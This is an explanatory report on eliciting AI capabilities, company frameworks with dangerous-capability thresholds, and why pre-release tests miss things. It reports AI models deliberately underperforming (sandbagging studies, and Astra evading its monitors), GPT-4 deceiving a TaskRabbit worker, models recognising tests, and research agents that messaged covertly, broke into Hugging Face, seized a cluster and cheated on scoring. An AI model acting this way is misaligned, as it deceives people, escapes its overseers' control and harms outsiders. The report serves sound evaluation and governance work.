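Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared the techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C does as well with a technique as a model trained with computation C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C. They took their data from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The figures are now dated, since they describe models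 from 2023 and earlier, but the effects were already large.

| Technique | Tested on | Gain, as a multiple of training computation | Cost of each use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | General language tests | Over 26 | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many tests | Over 9 | 10 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | Over 26 | 200 |
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Facts, mathematics and dates | Over 20 | 1 |
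| Software that runs the model as an agent | Programming | Over 10 | About 80 |
| Further training to follow instructions | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | 1 |

The last gain is less impressive than it looks, because the same training made no difference on many other language tests.

### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

Worked examples in the prompt can also lower a score, as OpenAI found when it gave Codex examples that contained bugs. More recent results are inconsistent. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study of models that deliberately underperform, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts on several models. One model gained 8 percentage points on a set of hacking exercises. But different models responded to different prompts, and apparently unrelated text sometimes helped as much as sensible advice.

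Models used to reason step by step only when asked to write out their working. Developers now train models to do this unasked, and the tester decides how much reasoning to allow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per response. They chose this limit because reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, peak at that amount.

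### Repeated attempts

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a tester can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all 50 attempts is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%. A tester who made only one attempt would probably record a failure.

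Repeated attempts usually help less than they would if every task were equally hard, because some tasks are much harder than others. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct a set of real software faults to repair. It fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every fault had carried a 15.9% chance of repair on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them.

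An average success rate of 5% is ambiguous. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, it will complete about 92% of the tasks when given fifty attempts at each. If it always succeeds on one task in twenty and never on the rest, it will still complete 5% with fifty attempts.

The user also has to be able to tell which attempt succeeded. Brown and colleagues gave mathematics problems to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model. With 100 attempts at each problem, it produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of them, and with 10,000 attempts, for 98.4%. But when the researchers picked a final answer automatically, by taking the most common one or having another model score them, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Someone trying to break into a computer can more easily tell which attempt worked, because a successful exploit gives them access, though repeated failures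 might alert the computer's owner.

McFadyen and colleagues found the same thing with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let each model submit answers repeatedly within one run and counted a task as solved if any submission was right. This added 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, the gain was 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they did not. Even 9 points is generous, since a user without the answers might have relied on a wrong submission.

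### Tools, supporting software and further training

Tools can make up for a large difference in model size. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, a model with 6.7 billion weights learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other programs. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. The further training to use these tools took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

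Supporting software, often called a scaffold, runs the model in a loop. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. Some scaffolds also replace older parts of the record with a summary, so the model can keep working when the full record is too long for it to read at once. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports large gains from long runs with scaffolds of this kind, but AISI could not determine exactly how much came from the scaffolds and how much from the models.

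This matters for the static-artifact assumption because supporting software can improve after a release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company may then need new safeguards, even if the model's own capabilities stay the same.

Further training changes the model itself. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested an open model with 14 billion weights on a set of security puzzles, and reports that further training raised its success rate from 2.0% to 7.7% with one attempt at each puzzle. Without that training, a second attempt raised the rate only to 3.0%, so the training helped much more than another try.

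A gain like this may come partly from teaching the model something new rather than bringing out what it could already do. If the weights are public, this distinction hardly matters to someone assessing misuse, since a criminal could run the same training. It matters more if the company offers the model only through an API and does not let customers train it.

### More computation at use

Testers usually cap how many tokens a model may use on a task, partly to control costs. AISI and the security company Irregular ran hacking tests with much higher caps than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

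AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at a little over 5 points each. The next 5 points would take nearly another 50 million tokens.

The effect varies greatly by subject. McFadyen and colleagues compared testers' usual budgets with larger ones and averaged the gains over their six models.

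| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

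The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. In July 2026 AISI reported that going from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised performance on TerminalBench by about 25%. Large usual budgets can't explain the result on the medical questions, where the usual budget is tiny and a far larger one still made almost no difference.

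Newer models usually reached higher scores at large token budgets, so a fixed cap may hide more of each new generation's ability. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the scores of all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied were still rising at 50 million tokens.

More tokens do not always help, even in security. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that improved negligibly when given a much larger token budget on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that on a set of defensive investigations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek models used. The only sure way to learn whether a token cap is lowering a model's score is to raise the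 cap and see whether the score changes.

### Experiments with a known hidden ability

Testers can't tell from these gains how close they have come to a model's full ability, because nobody knows what that ability is. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose full ability they knew. They trained each model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

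Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training worked well when they had good answers to train on. In programming and mathematics, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a model learns less from a single letter than from a full solution. Training on a weaker model's answers often left much of the performance hidden, however many answers they used. They pointed out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

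They also tried training without demonstrations, by letting the model attempt problems and reinforcing its successes. This recovered most of the performance in programming. It did worse in mathematics when the model was initially so weak that it rarely produced a right answer to reinforce. The same problem could arise with an ability that exceeds any human expert's, since nobody could write demonstrations of it.

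Taylor and colleagues made the exercise harder by not telling the testers which models had a hidden ability. One team prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability in tests, and a second team had to identify those two. Using mainly the models' answers and a variety of prompts, the second team judged one of the five correctly. Once it could also train the models, it judged two correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

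Training on one correct demonstration recovered the full performance of both underperforming models, though the testers ran out of time to try it on the second one during the exercise. It also raised some ordinary models' scores, in one case by 10 points on a science exam. One underperforming model's score on hacking exercises rose by about 35 points, although the password revealed only 13 points of hidden performance. At tic-tac-toe, training on one winning game brought most models close to a perfect score, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the moves. Their higher scores therefore don't necessarily mean they got better at the game.

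These experiments suggest that a low score from prompting alone is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability when its true ability is unknown. A score that stays low after training on good demonstrations is better evidence. But the experiments do not provide a correction that testers could add to every result. Both groups also warn that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one hidden for another reason, such as the model choosing to underperform.

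### Treating a result as a lower bound

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this reasoning to release decisions. It calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. Even so, it treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI commits to tracking those improvements and reassessing its evaluations as needed.

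AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that such tests are meant to find an upper bound. The criticism is fair, because a lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. AI Lab Watch wants companies to add a safety buffer, an allowance for what better elicitation might achieve. It also says that OpenAI had promised to test versions trained for particular kinds of misuse but did not do so.

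Davidson and colleagues suggested in 2023 that companies leave a buffer for gains from better elicitation. For example, if a company would add safeguards once a model could complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and it thinks better elicitation could add 20 points, it should add the safeguards when the measured success rate reaches 30%. The size of the buffer is hard to choose, because the gains from a larger token budget alone ranged from almost nothing to about 12 points. OpenAI writes that it takes this uncertainty into account when it judges whether a model has reached the levels it calls High and Critical, but it gives no figure.

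### Whose effort a test should match

If a tester trains a model specially, gives it 50 million tokens per task and counts any success in 250 attempts, the test may measure something that no real user would do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that tests reflect actual conditions of use as far as practical. A test of a model for customer service, for example, should resemble customers' real conversations.

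In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want researchers to measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model might do well on hacking puzzles and still be little help to an expert with good software, or to a beginner who cannot follow its instructions.

The usual reply is that testers should put in as much effort as the people who might misuse the model. OpenAI aims to match the high end of the effort it expects from such people, including further training of the model if it plans to publish the weights. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and how much computation they have access to. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, which indicate what almost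 anyone could do at the low end and what a well-funded group could do at the high end.

Some elicitation that sounds extreme is cheap. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60, so fifty attempts at one task would cost around $500. Further training costs more, but still far less than building a model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, and found that further training typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Of $50 million, 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. A criminal group could easily pay $5,000, but it would also need the model's weights or a service that let it train the model.

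By the same standard, the fifth claim is a weak objection to the bias auditors' work, because they were studying ordinary use. But it does apply to anyone who asks a general-purpose model to do something dangerous, gets a poor answer at the default settings and reports that the model can't do it.

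## How does a dangerous-capability threshold differ from a fairness threshold?

The sixth claim is that bias auditors never set a level of ability that would require anyone to act. They did have thresholds for unfairness, including a numerical one that American employment regulators adopted in 1978 to limit the difference between two groups. Under the thresholds that AI companies began to adopt in 2023, a company commits to take precautions once a model can do a specified thing.

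### The four-fifths rule

The regulators' rule compares selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer picks, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. Regulators generally took a ratio below four fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection method puts one group at a disadvantage.

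An employer whose test produces a low ratio can be challenged, but can defend the test by showing that it predicts how well people do the job. The ratio is also unstable when few people apply. An employer who hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.60, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.80. The employer in the first example could reach 0.80 by hiring 40% of the women, or by cutting the men's rate to 37.5% without hiring any more women.

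The rule covers only employment, but its ratio can be calculated for any decision with two outcomes. In ProPublica's data on COMPAS, 41.2% of black defendants and 65.2% of white defendants got a low score. If a low score counts as being selected, the ratio is 0.63. A perfect score would have rated as low exactly those people who had no new arrest. Its ratio would have been 0.80, which only just meets the standard, because the two groups had different re-arrest rates.

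Outside employment, auditors had no agreed fairness threshold. Raji and colleagues asked, when designing their internal audit, how close to parity a product must come to be acceptable, but did not give an answer. New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio.

The impact ratio does not depend on how capable a system is. Suppose a model succeeds for 10% of the men and 10% of the women who ask it to break into a computer network, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00. If the next version succeeds for 90% of each group, the ratio is still 1.00, and an auditor who looked only at the ratio would report no change.

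### A list of dangerous abilities

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to look for that kind of change. They defined an extreme risk by its scale, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and listed nine abilities that could contribute to one. A model might be good at hacking, deceiving people, persuading and manipulating them, political strategy, or getting or building weapons. It might also be able to carry out long plans, build other AI systems, tell whether someone is testing it, or escape its developer's control and keep copies of itself running.

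They left out generally useful skills such as understanding text, although hacking requires those too. They expected the worst cases to combine several abilities, and noted that a user can sometimes supply one the model lacks. Testing each ability separately could therefore miss a dangerous combination.

The separate tests proposed for a model's inclination to do harm would examine whether it pursues goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, colludes with other AI systems or gives in to malicious users.

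Shevlane and colleagues wanted testing to begin before the model existed and continue after its release, so their plan does not rest on the static-artifact assumption. A developer planning a large model would first test weaker ones and try to forecast the larger model's results. During training, it would repeat the tests at regular intervals. If the results were bad enough, it could look for the cause, change the training method, settle for a smaller model or pause. It would test again before release and expand access gradually. Testing would continue afterwards because users find new applications and ways of prompting, and the developer may update the model.

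Shevlane and colleagues did not set a threshold either. They wrote that "sufficiently concerning" results should delay or pause a training run, but not how concerning the results had to be. They also left out the harm a model does by performing an important job badly, which they thought existing accuracy tests would cover. The kind of warning they had in mind depends on a model succeeding at a dangerous task, so the mistakes that Gender Shades counted would never trigger it.

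### The first company frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In each, the company named dangerous abilities, described the levels that would call for stronger safeguards, and said how often it would test.

The companies tied the frequency of testing to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a company doubles its computation and its algorithms become twice as efficient, its effective compute rises fourfold. The table shows the increase in effective compute at which each company planned to retest. The last column assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, in which case a k-fold increase takes 12 × log₁₀ k months.

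| | Increase that called for new tests | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twofold | 3.6 months |
| Anthropic | Fourfold | 7.2 months |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold | 9.3 months |

Anthropic also promised to test at least every three months, because further training and better prompting can make a model more capable without much extra computation. At tenfold growth, the three-month deadline would normally come well before the fourfold trigger.

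Its first policy also included a safety buffer, with tests meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a model that only just passed would take more than nine months to use up that buffer. Even without the three-month deadline, the next test would come after about seven months.

Anthropic could not fully carry out this careful design. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some of the tasks named in the policy without changing the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, Anthropic did not design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not confidently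 predict how far a model was from the threshold.

Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. The three-day delay was minor, but the missing buffer matters because without it a test shows only that a model was below the threshold on the day it was tested. Critics found the same weakness in the snapshot audits.

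### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework around two levels, High and Critical, and set both for three kinds of ability. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm much more dangerous, and one at the Critical level could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

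| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
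| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does AI research better than any human, or makes a generation of progress take a fifth of the time for several months |

A model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and it committed to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards.

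OpenAI also uses fixed baselines. It measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and help with research against what its staff could do in 2024. This corrects a weakness in its GPT-2 release, when it compared each version only with the previous one. OpenAI may still lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the other company.

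The new version dropped the twofold trigger. OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could now produce new abilities with less training than before, which made effective compute a poorer guide to when to test. OpenAI now tests every frontier model it plans to release. It tests again if an update brings an unexpectedly large gain, or if it changes the conditions of use significantly, for example by publishing the weights or letting customers train the model. Either of those changes in use may leave the company's own copy of the model exactly as it was, so an auditor who assumed that only a new model needs a new test would have no reason to examine it again.

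For each area, OpenAI sets scores on automated tests that would indicate a model may have reached a given level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, weighs those scores with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and advises the company's leaders.

The companies disagreed about which abilities belonged on the list. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 but removed it in 2025, because it did not think the risk met its definition of severe harm. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses lower "alert" scores as a sign that a model may be getting close to one. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert score for one of the cybersecurity levels, though Google judged that it had not reached the level itself.

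In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and a model that crosses a capability threshold needs the safeguards of the next level. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security half of the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic calls that a minor revision, but changing a standard just before having to meet it invites doubt about how firm the standard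 is.

Anthropic found its threshold for AI research harder to assess. In March 2025 it had split this threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". If the model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to report on the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised such reports for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway.

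Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Under the old one, it had committed to pausing training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. In Version 3.0, it no longer promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Instead, Anthropic publishes safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports that estimate the combined risk from all its released models.

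Anthropic explained that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, that governments had not followed with binding rules, and that one company probably could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The last two reasons have little to do with measurement. Even with a perfect test for AI R&D-4, Anthropic might have had to stop while its competitors continued.

The new approach has two advantages. A Risk Report can consider a danger that builds up gradually, whereas a threshold has no effect until somebody decides a model has crossed it. Outsiders can also check a written argument, and METR has since reviewed one. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

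The case against the rewrite is mainly about timing. The old promise was valuable because Anthropic made it before it had a powerful model to sell and rivals to keep up with. It withdrew the promise as its models neared the point where it might have had to pause. A Risk Report can still lead to a pause, but the people who stand to lose from one now have more freedom to decide against it. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. This does not replace the commitment, because any company is free to do that.

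If Anthropic would have abandoned the promise under pressure anyway, dropping it openly was more honest than keeping it, and showed governments more clearly what to expect from voluntary policies. But this is also a strong argument against relying on such policies, since a company nearing its own threshold can rewrite it.

Version 3.1 came out less than six weeks after 3.0 and also clarified a definition. Anthropic had described a new research threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. If half of all progress came from researchers' work and half from more computation, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by only 50%. Anthropic confirmed that it meant the overall rate. In version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, it revised its threshold for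 new chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the danger it was worried about.

### What happened when Astra neared the Critical level

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and experts' assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

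Before it had settled the question, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. On 18 August, many training runs and tests still had to be moved to more secure systems.

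A second event makes it hard to tell how much of OpenAI's response was due to the threshold. During a hacking test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI might have done much of this without any framework, but it attributes the extra monitoring of Astra specifically to the finding of 7 August.

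Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, although models were already approaching or reaching the Critical levels.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. All were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

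Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack let the attacker run commands on the computer once a file was opened in the browser. The operating system attack gave a user with no special rights complete control of the machine.

OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish. The published account details only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence, but outsiders cannot tell how many systems it counted or how many would have been enough. OpenAI described its conclusion as a judgement on all the evidence together.

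OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Its rules allowed this, since even a Critical model may go on sale if the company judges its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It is less clear whether the company kept its promise to halt development. It had continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls, and it restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was at the Critical level. The promise applied only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company decided when it had done so and when the evidence was good enough for a finding.

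Astra also illustrates the difference between ability and inclination. OpenAI gave it and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more able model, never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when told to evade its monitors. This makes it harder to rely on a reassuring result about either ability or inclination.

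In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level in AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting this.

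### Are the thresholds too vague to apply?

Anthropic's difficulties support the objection that these thresholds are too vague for anyone to know when a model has crossed one. OpenAI's definitions also depend on words that honest experts could disagree about, such as "meaningful", "many" and "reasonably". Mowshowitz thought the GPT-6.2 models were probably not Critical in biology, but was not confident.

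A numerical threshold would remove some of this doubt, but it could also misclassify models. If OpenAI had set the Critical level at 90% on ExploitBench, Astra's perfect score would have placed it at that level. But the score might have come partly from flaws it had seen in training, and a weaker model that had memorised the answers would have crossed the line as well. A capable model could also fall short, scoring 60% only because its testers allowed it too few tokens. The four-fifths rule avoids these problems because an employer's selection rates record decisions already made, whereas a capability score is evidence of what somebody might do with the model later.

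In practice, the companies have added safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. This makes a vague threshold less dangerous, because doubt leads to more safeguards. It also gives a company a reason to improve its tests, since better evidence could show that some precautions are unnecessary. But the approach works only if the company admits its doubt. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that its assessment was subjective and still concluded that the model was below the threshold, though it wrote the risk report that crossing the threshold would have required.

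In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a way to depend less on such findings. It calls for a company to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), whether or not anyone has shown that the model can do something dangerous. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on the framework.

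The objection is strongest for AI research, where companies have to estimate how much a model speeds up work that people and computers do together. It is weaker for hacking, because an attack on a real browser either gives the attacker control or fails. OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from suspecting that Astra was at the Critical level to concluding that it was.

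## Do frontier evaluations also test a fixed object?

A capability test runs on one version of a model, with one set of tools, over a few days or weeks. Testers generally know this and often write it down, but some of their results have gone out of date within days of a model's release.

### The 2023 test of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), test early versions. ARC's team, ARC Evals (later METR), wanted to know whether GPT-4, given a little money and access to computers, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself hard to shut down.

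ARC Evals connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included phishing a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server, and getting people to do small jobs through TaskRabbit. In the best-known run, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had poor eyesight. A researcher operated the web browser on the model's instructions because the team had no good tool that let the model browse directly.

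ARC Evals found GPT-4 ineffective at the full task of copying itself and gathering resources. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), published three days after GPT-4's release, covers these tests and similar ones on Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI acknowledged two limits on the finding in GPT-4's system card, the safety document it published with the model. ARC Evals could not train the model further for the tasks, and it never had access to the final version. The final version could take in longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems, two areas where weakness had limited the earlier versions.

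Nine days after the release, OpenAI also announced plug-ins that let ChatGPT run code and browse the web, a task that a researcher had done by hand.

This doesn't show that the testers thought GPT-4 would stay the same. Later that year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested four simple agents on 12 tasks of this kind. The agents completed only the easiest ones. The researchers warned that further training could make the existing models much more capable, and that their results gave little assurance about the next generation unless somebody also tested it during training. They understood the problem well, but their published results still describe only the models as they were when tested.

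### How a result comes apart from the model in use

Sometimes the company releases a different version from the one it tested. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. The o3 released the following April solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The set of problems had changed between the two tests, and OpenAI may have let the model use more computation, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gap came from differences in the model.

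Published results seldom contain enough detail to settle such questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The same model might appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and only the second label identifies a version. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Missing version information is an old problem, since Model cards had already asked developers to record the version in 2018.

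What a model can do may also change after the test when it gains tools, as with the plug-ins, or works with other copies of itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave each other messages. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and OpenAI concluded that this took them well beyond what any one agent might have achieved. A tester who had measured a single agent would have underestimated the group, even though every copy had the same weights.

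Time is another limit. In their proposal for frontier AI audits, Brundage and colleagues describe a basic audit that typically lasts a few weeks and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. They think it can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard methods but would miss those that only sophisticated elicitation brings out. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. Testers in a hurry also reuse old settings. In the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* (2025), a METR researcher said the team had capped each attempt at 2 million tokens because earlier agents stopped improving well before that, and acknowledged that the cap might be out of date. AISI has since found gains on some hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens.

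A longer test would tell auditors more about their model, but another model may matter more by the time they publish. If the longest time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows by about 60% during a three-month audit.

The last problem is test recognition, where a model works out that it is being tested and behaves differently. This is most damaging to tests of inclination, where the tester wants to see what a model does when nobody is checking, but it can also spoil a test of ability if the model holds back. METR (2026) raised this problem in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR thought test recognition might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed.

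METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, though not negligible. It added that it was confident partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is a reasonable inference, but it means part of the evidence for the model's safety came from releasing it.

### Why a test before release can come too late

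The company frameworks of 2023 treated release as the main point at which a model could start to do harm, though they also had rules for training. On that assumption, testing before release is early enough. In the summer of 2026, several companies learned that their models had harmed outsiders during the tests.

OpenAI's case began with research models it never meant to release. According to its August account, an agent left a message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should have had no access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what the team's observations meant, so the company resumed testing its models' hacking skills after some repairs.

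Over the following days the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face and later gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on the 19th, nearly ten weeks after the first message. The company connected the two events on the 20th and announced this publicly on the 21st. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule requiring tests before each release might never have applied to it.

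The design of the test contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program required more, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score.

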